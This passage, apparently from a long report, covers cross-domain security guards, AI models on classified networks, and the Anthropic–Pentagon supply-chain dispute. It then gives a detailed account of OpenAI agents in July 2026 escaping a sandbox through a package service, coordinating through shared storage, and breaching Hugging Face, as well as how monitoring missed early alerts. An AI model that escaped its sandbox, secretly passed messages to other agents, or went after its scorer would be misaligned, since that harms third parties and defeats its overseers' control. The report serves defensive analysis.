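| Yes/no answer | 1 | 9 | 8,000,000 |
| One of 1,024 codes | 10 | 1 | 800,000 |
| Page of English text, at one bit per character | 3,000 | 1 | 2,667 |

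The supply office can easily notice 800,000 orders, but a single order is enough to leak a date. Yes/no answers are more restrictive, but nine of them can leak the same date, and one can reveal whether a ship will sail tomorrow. The number of bits that can leak therefore does not measure how much harm the leak would do.

These figures leave out when a message is sent. If the office may send its yes/no answer at any second within an hour, the choice among 3,600 possible times could carry nearly 12 more bits, far more than the answer's content, as with the Pump's receipts. Sending all answers at a fixed time would remove most of this information but add some delay. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring the size, number and timing of transfers, which helps detect unusual patterns but doesn't remove the information in normal ones.

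A designer can also reduce the number of bits without removing useful fields. If each order must state a price and the guard has its own copy of the supplier's price list, the guard can look up the price by product code and reject any other, so the price field carries no additional information. A freely chosen delivery date does carry information, but the form can limit the choices. If the supplier delivers only on Mondays, a form that offers the next four Mondays carries two bits, while one that accepts any date in the year carries more than eight.

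Complex documents are much harder to limit in this way. A photograph, for example, has millions of pixels whose colours can change slightly without anyone noticing. Word-processing files can also carry hidden data in their fonts, spacing and properties. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a guard can narrow the covert channels in such data but is unlikely to remove the risk. If a picture could hide a million bits and a guard removed 99.9% of that capacity, the remaining 1,000 bits could still hold several encryption keys.

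The format of a message limits how much information an AI agent can put in it, however the agent behaves. A manipulated agent that can only choose one of 1,024 codes can send at most ten bits in the content of each message, while the same agent writing a one-page summary can send thousands. An office that needs the summary has to rely on the decision whether to release it, or on limiting what the agent could read before writing it.

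### Raise the Bar

Most buyers can't tell from a product description whether a guard has independent filters or a way around them. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets security requirements for guards and oversees their testing. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the agency's Raise the Bar programme as a strategy for improving the design, assessment and use of cross-domain solutions. The programme is meant to cover every such system that protects classified US government information or is sold for export.

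The fullest public account is *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a set of Defense Department slides. The NSA's office had been operating since 2017 and formally took over from an earlier body in February 2019. It updates the requirements every year to reflect new threats, new technology and newly found flaws. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 confirmed the office's authority. It also required defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*. US Strategic Command's trouble counting its computers in 2008 suggests why such an inventory is useful.

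#### Laboratory and site tests

A system must normally be on the NSA's approved list before the Defense Department will connect it to a classified network. New guards go through a full laboratory assessment that tests every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. If a developer changes a product that has already passed, a shorter assessment covers the changes. Another checks whether the developer has fixed the problems that an earlier assessment found.

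A guard can pass laboratory tests and still have bad rules. For example, a site might permit a free-text field that nobody considered in the laboratory. The programme therefore also includes tests of rule sets and tests where the guard will operate, or where staff configure it before delivery. Guards in military vehicles and aircraft may also need tests to show that they won't interfere with safety. After approval, the system needs regular updates and a new accreditation every year.

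Adam advises buying an existing product where possible, or modifying one. Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Officials are pressing organisations to replace local guards with shared services run by specialised providers, which should cost less to secure and maintain over time. The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious about large shared systems, because connecting more networks and allowing more types of data can make a system harder to check and give attackers more places to attack. A shared service is probably better for an office that can't employ specialists, as long as the office doesn't have to accept broader rules than it needs.

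#### Requirements outsiders cannot read

The public can find out how the NSA organises its tests, but not the detailed requirements a guard has to meet to pass them. Adam lists the titles of several documents, including the design requirements and the procedure for security assessments, but the documents are only available on a restricted government network. The NSA likewise keeps its library of standards on Intelink, the intelligence community's internal network.

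Keeping the requirements secret may make it harder for attackers to prepare for the tests or study the defences. It also prevents a hospital or software company from using the requirements to build its own guard, and independent researchers from judging whether the requirements are strict enough. The Australian guidance is more useful to such organisations because anyone can read its principles, but it leaves out most of the detailed controls, which the Australian Signals Directorate provides on request.

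### Certification in practice

Loughry's thesis gives an unusually close view of testing, although it predates Raise the Bar. He followed two attempts to certify versions of one guard, which he calls R. By the first attempt, the developer had been working on R for nearly 15 years, and it was running at hundreds of classified sites. Loughry worked on the product and wrote the main security document for the attempt that failed, so he had access that outsiders lack, but he was also judging work he had taken part in.

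#### The failed evaluation

In the first attempt, the developer sought a certificate under the international Common Criteria scheme, which Loughry says costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. The developer expected the process to be easy because other authorities had tested R many times.

Documentation was a serious problem. The evaluation required detailed design descriptions, but some of the originals were lost and others were many versions out of date. Loughry tried to generate replacements automatically from the source code. The developer and the testing laboratory also changed project managers at least six times between them, though Loughry thinks this was more a symptom of the project's problems than their cause.

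The customer cancelled the project less than a week before the last documents were due. At the customer's request, a government security agency had reviewed the larger system that would contain the guard and judged that system unfit for its purpose, mainly because of a part other than the guard. Loughry believes that the evaluation of the guard would probably have succeeded, so its failure is little evidence of whether the guard was secure.

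#### The successful certification

The second attempt used a new set of US government rules and took about ten months, from November 2009 to August 2010. The list of security requirements had 653 lines, compared with about 40 under the previous rules. One phase of testing produced 101 findings. The developer fixed 25 with software changes and dealt with about 40 others by changing the configuration or documentation. Testers judged some of the rest invalid, and the developer left a few unfixed.

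Outsiders cannot judge how secure the guard was from the number of findings, because the details are classified and a finding could be anything from a serious flaw to a leftover administration tool. Testers complained that some old problems had not been fixed and that new ones kept appearing. The developer complained that the testers had turned on every feature at once, which no real site would do. Raise the Bar now requires full assessments to cover every feature. This is sensible because a site may later turn on a feature that it did not need at first, but testing unrealistic combinations can take up time that testers could spend on the settings people will actually use.

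The first operational site approved the new version in August 2010, while penetration testers were still looking for ways to break in. Approval meant that the official responsible for the site had accepted the remaining risk, even if the testers were still finding problems.

#### The cost of delay

A long certification can leave users without a guard. The aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt went into a shipyard in 2007 for nine months of work, which was supposed to include installing a new guard for its command computers. The guard was not ready when the ship sailed, and the shared picture of the ships and aircraft around it was not fully working. Specialists later flew out to install the guard at sea. The ship waited almost 17 months in all, mostly for testing of a new version of the software.

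The delay began when the manufacturer stopped selling the computers that the certified operating system needed. Its newer computers could not run that version of the system, so the guard's developer had to move to a newer one, which meant certifying the guard again. Between 1998 and 2006, the developer ran short of approved computers three times and had to take used ones from Navy ships.

Certification could make a guard less secure because it applied to an exact version of the operating system, and installing a security update would have invalidated it. Some classified sites therefore ran old systems without the latest updates and relied on other protections. The current programme seems to handle this better, since Adam says that guards need regular updates while in use and that testers can assess only what has changed. Neither Adam nor the NSA's public page gives figures for how long these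 shorter assessments take.

#### Repeating tests

Loughry attributes much of the cost to distrust between the organisations that a guard connects. Each organisation wants its own tests before it lets its data through. The same contractors often run these tests using the same or similar procedures, so the organisations pay several times for much the same information. He argues that the organisations have confused repeated testing with defence in depth, which needs protections that differ from one another.

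Loughry's own case shows that a new examiner can still be worth the money. One agency had evaluated R many times, but a different agency then found a weakness that everyone had overlooked for years. This is consistent with his argument, since the second agency brought different people and possibly different methods. It suggests that organisations should share the results of routine tests and spend the savings on examiners who will try something new.

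### The thin public record of failures

The overlooked weakness in R is one of the few specific flaws in a military guard to be reported publicly, but Loughry can't say what it was or whether anyone had exploited it. The Australian guidance describes ways guards might fail but no actual incidents. Adam lists threats such as malicious insiders and accidental releases, also without examples. The NSA studies threats to cross-domain solutions and shares what it learns, but its public page gives none of the results.

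This record does not show whether guards fail rarely or often. The organisations that use them have strong reasons to keep failures secret, and nobody has published how many messages guards handle or how many they wrongly release, so their failure rate cannot be compared with that of air gaps or diodes. Flaws that testers find before a guard goes into service are not evidence that guards often fail in use, because testing is meant to find them.

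The secret records may also be missing some failures. If someone hides information in an order that meets every rule, the guard will log it as a normal order. The agency could count the leak as a failure only after discovering it some other way.

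## AI models placed inside classified networks

An organisation can run an AI model on the same network as its sensitive data, so that an analyst can ask the model about a Secret document without sending it to the developer's servers. Less data then has to leave the network, which leaves less for a guard to inspect. US defence agencies now run several commercial models this way.

### What runs on US government networks

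US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using it that year in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

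By late 2026 most of this work had moved from Anthropic to other developers after a dispute over contract terms. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in September that the move was about 90% complete on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said these users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so his remarks are better evidence of which models the military uses than of how good they are.

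In June 2026 Palantir and the chip maker NVIDIA announced that Palantir would adapt NVIDIA's Nemotron models for government agencies to run in air-gapped environments. The models are open-weight, meaning NVIDIA publishes the numbers that determine how they behave (the weights), so customers can keep and alter their own copies. Agencies could train the models on their own data, own the results and keep improving them with feedback from live operations. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports these claims by the companies but names no agency that had installed the system.

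Much military AI use happens on unclassified networks. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, for example, handles sensitive but unclassified work. It offered Google's Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

### Air gaps and government clouds

Many government models probably run in a cloud region rather than behind a true air gap. A cloud region here is a group of data centres that a commercial provider sets aside for government customers. It can be closed to the public internet but still have controlled connections to the agencies' networks, the provider's administrators and a guard that brings in files.

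In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified information, which allowed agencies to use it for sensitive work but not for classified work. Anthropic also holds a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, which lets it support classified projects. Neither approval determines which network arrangement a model uses.

The difference between a cloud region and an air gap matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent in a cloud region may be able to reach the outside indirectly through an internal service, which it could not do behind an air gap. A buyer therefore needs a list of every connection and what it carries, whatever the seller calls the product.

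### What stays inside, and what it costs

The customer runs the model inside the classified domain, where prompts, documents and answers remain. The developer has no presence in that domain. Anthropic cannot view the Defense Department's prompts to Claude, according to evidence the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The main drawback is that users get models late. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). GenAI.mil is unclassified, and classified networks may well take longer. If a developer releases a new version every two months and an agency needs four months to test each one, the agency's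 staff will always be two versions behind, even if the tests overlap.

To update Claude, an agency has to import a new model that Anthropic has trained, because it can't patch the old one like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the Defense Department test each new model's security and compare its answers with those of people and other models on realistic prompts. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. This process is slow, but a deployed model can't change on its own, so staff use the same model that the testers approved.

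A model on an isolated network also has no live web access. In Nextgov's *Bridging the gap*, two employees of Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, describe an analyst who needs to follow social media and commercial imagery while the AI tool sits on a classified network. They recommend automatically transferring the public material to that network and say this can cut the work from hours to minutes, but they give no measurements. Outsiders can also easily plant prompt injections in social media.

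Anthropic also loses the ability to monitor its model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Government staff therefore have to notice for themselves if somebody misuses the model or an agent starts working around its restrictions. They know their own work better than a developer would, but they see only their own networks and may miss a trick that a developer has seen with other customers. Faults are also harder to report, because an analyst would have to get a Secret conversation released before sending it to the developer.

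Government systems may also connect a model to fewer tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface through which other programs use a model, and that users couldn't build agents there or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified portal. Access may vary, since a Navy photograph published with the article shows GenAI.mil staff training sailors to build agents. But if the estimate is roughly right, much of the benefit of AI comes from connections to other systems, which isolation is designed to restrict.

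### Users with different permissions

The CIA's failure to compartment its hacking tools showed why people on the same classified network should not all have access to the same files. An agent that can read every file might show users information they aren't cleared to see. The US Air Force hopes to prevent this with multi-level security, which keeps information at different classification levels on one system but shows each user only what they are cleared to see. Its AI strategy prioritizes automating multi-level security, according to *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026).

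Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, whose advice Collins summarises, explains that most government uses of AI combine a general-purpose model with the agency's own data through retrieval-augmented generation. This works in four steps:

1. A user asks a question.
2. A search program looks for relevant passages in an index of the agency's documents.
3. The program adds those passages to the prompt.
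4. The model writes an answer based on the question and the passages.

The permission check belongs in step 2. If the search program doesn't strictly enforce classification levels, it may give the model a passage that the user isn't cleared to read, and the answer may repeat it. Checking only the finished answer is much less reliable, because the model may have reworded the secret.

Wilcom recommends a single index in which each passage carries attributes such as its classification, so that the search program can filter by them. He is wary of dividing the documents into separate stores because this could lose context or make the system harder to run. But with separate stores, a fault in one filter can't expose everything.

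The filter also has to check the permissions of the person who asked, so the agent should search with that person's rights. If it searches with its own account and that account can read every file, each user in effect gets the agent's clearance. The agent shouldn't carry notes from one person's session into another's. If several people share a conversation, it should use only passages that all of them may read.

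Filtering retrieved passages does not control what a model learned in training. The Palantir and NVIDIA system would let agencies train models on their own data, but a model's weights do not carry a label for each fact. A model trained on files from several compartments might repeat their contents to any user. The cautious rule is to let people use such a model only if they may read everything in its training data. Retrieval works better when users have different permissions, because the search program can check each passage against the user's permissions.

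Retrieval still depends on correct labels. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Officials blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" in the current system. The pilot could make labels more accurate, but if the AI marks a Secret file as Unclassified, even a search program working correctly will show it to people who are not cleared to see it.

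### Summaries more sensitive than their sources

Suppose the supply office has three Unclassified files about one ship: an order for 40 days of food, a booking for a harbour pilot on the 14th, and a notice recalling the crew from leave on the 13th. A clerk asks an agent to summarise the week's paperwork, and the agent writes that the ship will leave on the 14th for about 40 days. The clerk was allowed to read all three files, but the summary contains part of the ship's sailing schedule, which is classified Secret.

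The label rules from the 1970s set only a minimum:

label(summary) ≥ the highest label among the files it draws on.

Since all three files are Unclassified, the rule permits an Unclassified summary. US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new, but somebody has to notice that they do. An archive of 500,000 files contains about 125 billion pairs, so nobody can decide in advance which combinations are sensitive. A filter that checks one document at a time, as Wilcom's would, does not detect sensitive combinations.

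Clerks could always combine files, but it took time and they usually had to be looking for something. An agent can do it in seconds as a side effect of an ordinary request. The office could limit how many files the agent uses per task, which would make some answers less complete. It could also treat every summary as Secret until a person has reviewed it, which would create a lot of work. Neither measure would stop a user from asking about the food, the pilot and the crew separately and putting the answers together.

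If a summary draws on one file from compartment A and another from compartment B, only people who have access to both may read it. An agent that reads across many compartments will therefore write reports that few colleagues can open, and staff will be tempted to remove the compartment labels to make the reports useful.

### The developer's influence

An isolated network can keep a developer from seeing how people use its model, but the developer has already shaped the model's behaviour through training. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic became partly about how much this influence matters.

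Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow this in February 2026. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or interfere with government systems. He acted under two laws, so the case went to two courts. The department also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. After six months, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved, which suggests that a model is hard to replace once other systems depend on it.

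The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude directly. Michael said in a declaration on 17 March that the company was reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Michael discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration a week later, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

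When an agency installs a model update on a classified network, it gives the developer a way to change what happens inside the network without seeing the results. The main danger is therefore to integrity, although a misbehaving model could also leak secrets through reports that later leave the network.

#### The California ruling

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also held that the law behind this designation, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic.

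Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had not explained why its own tests would fail to catch them. The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but Lin did not think that a supplier's open insistence on contract terms was a reason to expect secret sabotage.

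#### The appeals ruling

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law defines the risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

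The majority did not think the lack of a kill switch decided the case. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law does not require a bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

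Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, and thought Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

#### How strong each side's case is

The majority was right that a developer can influence a model on a network it cannot reach. But this is equally true of OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is riskier. The evidence about refusals is also limited. The incident Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

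The government's stronger argument was that Anthropic might add restrictions later, which matters to a customer that needs regular updates. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it. The department said this would not cover Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules appeared able to handle subcontractors.

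Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

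#### Depending less on one developer

Michael now wants the Pentagon to use models from several developers, and called its earlier reliance on one a mistake. Using several would make it easier to drop a supplier that falls behind or refuses a task. The Pentagon would also have to test updates from more companies, and any update could introduce a fault.

An open-weight model also reduces the dependence, because an agency with its own copy of Nemotron can keep using it whatever NVIDIA decides later, and can train it further instead of waiting for a new version. The copy still retains whatever NVIDIA trained into the original. In-house training may also fall behind the leading developers, in which case the agency will eventually have to import another model and test it from the beginning.

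## OpenAI's research sandbox and the July 2026 breach

Classified networks protect data from outsiders, and the models on them mostly answer questions for cleared staff. An AI developer's test environment must instead protect outsiders from agents that run their own code, including some that the developer has told to attack software. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a sandbox that had no direct internet connection by exploiting flaws in an internal software service that had one. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face.

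### The intended design

OpenAI uses sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to carry out the actions a model chooses during training and testing. In the intended setup, as described in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, a compartment with its own files and programs that shares the operating system's core with other containers on the same machine. An agent in a container had ordinary tools, such as a command line, Python and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately from these tools.

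Access varied with the task. Some runs had no internet access or tools at all. Others could read websites through an internal service called WebCache, which applied central rules. For software packages, containers contacted an internal service instead of the public collections. This service ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, on OpenAI's own machines. It kept copies of packages and handed them to the containers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the service itself had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages. The permitted connections therefore formed a chain:

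container → package service → internet

OpenAI chose a single internal source because it is easier to supervise than thousands of outside ones and made installation more reliable. The company also wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, visits to forbidden sites and gaps in its records of models' network activity. It says the rules balanced security and usefulness given its understanding of the threat at the time. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", although it was not strictly air-gapped.

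The incident centred on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. The sandbox therefore had to contain agents that were good at breaking software, had been told to do so, and might have no legitimate way to finish some tasks.

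### From the first alert to the full report

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
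| 5 July | After the package service fails, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
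| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The failure was in the decision that followed. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed less serious than it was.

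Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects this alert with the internal team's observation a month earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. The intrusion began two weeks after the first alert, and OpenAI detected its agents' activity eight days later. By then Hugging Face had already found and announced the break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

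The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary of the same date used "should have". "Should have" is fairer, because staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

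Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. An outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow date range. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them in June.

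### Why the boundary gave way

The central weakness was transitive access. An agent could reach only the package service, and the service needed the internet to do its work. Each connection was reasonable by itself, but together they gave the agent a possible way out. Under Lampson's rule, the service had to be either trusted or confined. It was not confined, because it could reach the internet, and the design's trust in it turned out to be misplaced.

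This problem can be easy to miss when each machine has its own list of permitted connections. Suppose a sandbox may contact 10 internal services, and each of them may contact 10 other destinations. The sandbox's list has 10 entries, but up to 110 destinations are within two steps of it. A flaw in any of the 10 services could expose the destinations behind it. To find the real boundary, staff have to follow every chain of connections to its end, much as nuclear plant staff are supposed to follow every cable from a critical device.

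OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but, as at Davis-Besse, another route was open. Stricter rules on the sandbox's direct connections would not have helped, because that route used a connection the rules allowed.

#### An import service that kept what agents wrote

The service was meant only to supply packages to the containers, but it could also store material that the containers sent back. Many supposedly separate runs could therefore read and write the same storage. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another there. At first they could do this without exploiting a software flaw, because the credentials they used to fetch packages were enough.

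According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in the period it studied, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in complete isolation from one another. METR understood that Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could notice others installing packages before any of them left a message.

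Separate containers therefore did not create separate security domains. Isolating runs from each other matters even without internet access, because agents that share storage can divide up work and build on one another's discoveries. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator access to the service with material that earlier agents had left behind. Deleting each container at the end of its run would not have removed anything stored in the shared service.

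#### Credentials shared between runs

Many research runs used the same credentials for the package service. This had the same drawbacks as sharing administrator passwords on the CIA's development network. Giving each run its own credentials, set to expire when the run ended, would have made it easier to notice odd behaviour and cut off a single agent.

They would not have been enough to contain the agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents regained internet access on 8 July. Agents also found another way to leave messages in the service.

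#### One service with too many jobs

Artifactory supplied software, held shared files and stood between the sandboxes and the internet, so a single flaw in it could undermine the isolation of runs both from one another and from the outside. A military guard does only part of this work and is tested specifically for ways to get past it, whereas Artifactory is a general tool for distributing software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer knew about.

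In early July, OpenAI addressed the flaws it had found but left the underlying design in place. It took the compromised service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weak points it had identified and restricted the requests that agents could make. It reported the main flaw to JFrog on 6 July. These repairs were useful, but the rebuilt service still connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so another unknown flaw could let agents out again. Agents found such a flaw within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

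No outsider had manipulated the agents, so the incident is a case of overstepping. OpenAI attributes it mainly to agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were more interested in how the scoring program worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents' motive matters for training but much less for the network, because an agent following hidden instructions in a downloaded file could have used the same route through the package service.

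### OpenAI's remedies

In its emergency response, OpenAI cut connections as well as repairing software. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, sharply reduced outbound traffic from the research containers and deleted their private links to WebCache. It required every run to use a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound access. It also blocked access to the package service, then removed the service from the research container environment. Responders rebuilt the compromised systems and added controls to stop anyone from creating new entry points from the internet. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

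The technical report then set out longer-term changes, some of them still in progress in August.

| Area | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|
| Internet access | High-risk or untrusted runs may not reach the internet directly or transitively. They may use only a cached internet service, where a specific workflow needs it. Other runs need case-by-case approval to use that service, including for live pages. |
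| Other connections | Research systems may contact only a tightly controlled list of destinations. The limits also cover indirect paths through shared services, cloud systems and private links. |
| Network isolation | Two separate layers protect high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls stop a run or compromised service from changing its own boundary. |
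| Code execution | High-risk or untrusted code must run inside virtual machines. |
| Supporting services | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that these runs can still reach. |
| Security testing | OpenAI's own models look for weaknesses and repeatedly test whether the boundaries hold. |
| Monitoring | More sensors watch machines, accounts and networks for intrusions and unusual transfers. Decoys and automatic probes test whether the alarms work. |
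| Model behaviour | Training discourages cheating and unauthorised access, and rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. |
| Incident response | Clearer rules determine who must hear about a problem and who can stop a run or restart it. |

The ban on transitive access deals most directly with what went wrong, because it applies to everything a run can reach through other services. It is also hard to enforce, because staff have to know every connection, and an engineer can break the rule without touching the sandbox by giving an internal service new internet access for an unrelated reason. OpenAI acknowledges that several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap, which is one reason it wants to test the boundaries continuously.

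The exception for a cached internet service also needs care. An agent can read pages collected beforehand without any outside contact. But if the service also fetches live pages for other runs, it has an internet connection, and software has to keep the two uses apart. A service meant for reading the web can also let agents change things on it. In May, agents in a different research project used WebCache to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but the May activity is a reason to control which requests such a service accepts as well as which sites it can visit.

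Like the filters in a guard, the two layers of isolation help most if one can fail without the other. The benefit largely disappears if one administrator account can change both. This is why OpenAI added controls to stop a compromised service from altering network boundaries, although its staff must still be able to change them.

A container shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program take over the whole machine. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which puts another barrier between the agent's code and the host. Virtual machines would have made it harder for agents to gain control of the machines under their sandboxes, but would not have protected a package service that the virtual machines could still contact over the network.

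#### Monitoring and better-behaved models

OpenAI now monitors models' tool use and their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting an issue. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The opposite default seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

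OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors when it reached that conclusion. They may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before. By September, OpenAI also said it monitored all runs of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and required an alignment check before staff could use it.

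Ordinary product safeguards also seem to make a large difference. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. But a developer working at OpenAI's scale can't rely on these safeguards alone. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and if a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 that took part in the attack, seven would have remained. Those seven might have achieved much less without the others' help, but one capable agent may be enough if a way out exists.

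OpenAI said on 21 July that it was accepting slower research in return for the new, stricter controls. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and only some research had resumed. An organisation with less money or more impatient customers might find it hard to keep such restrictions in place.

### Would an air gap or a diode have contained the agents?

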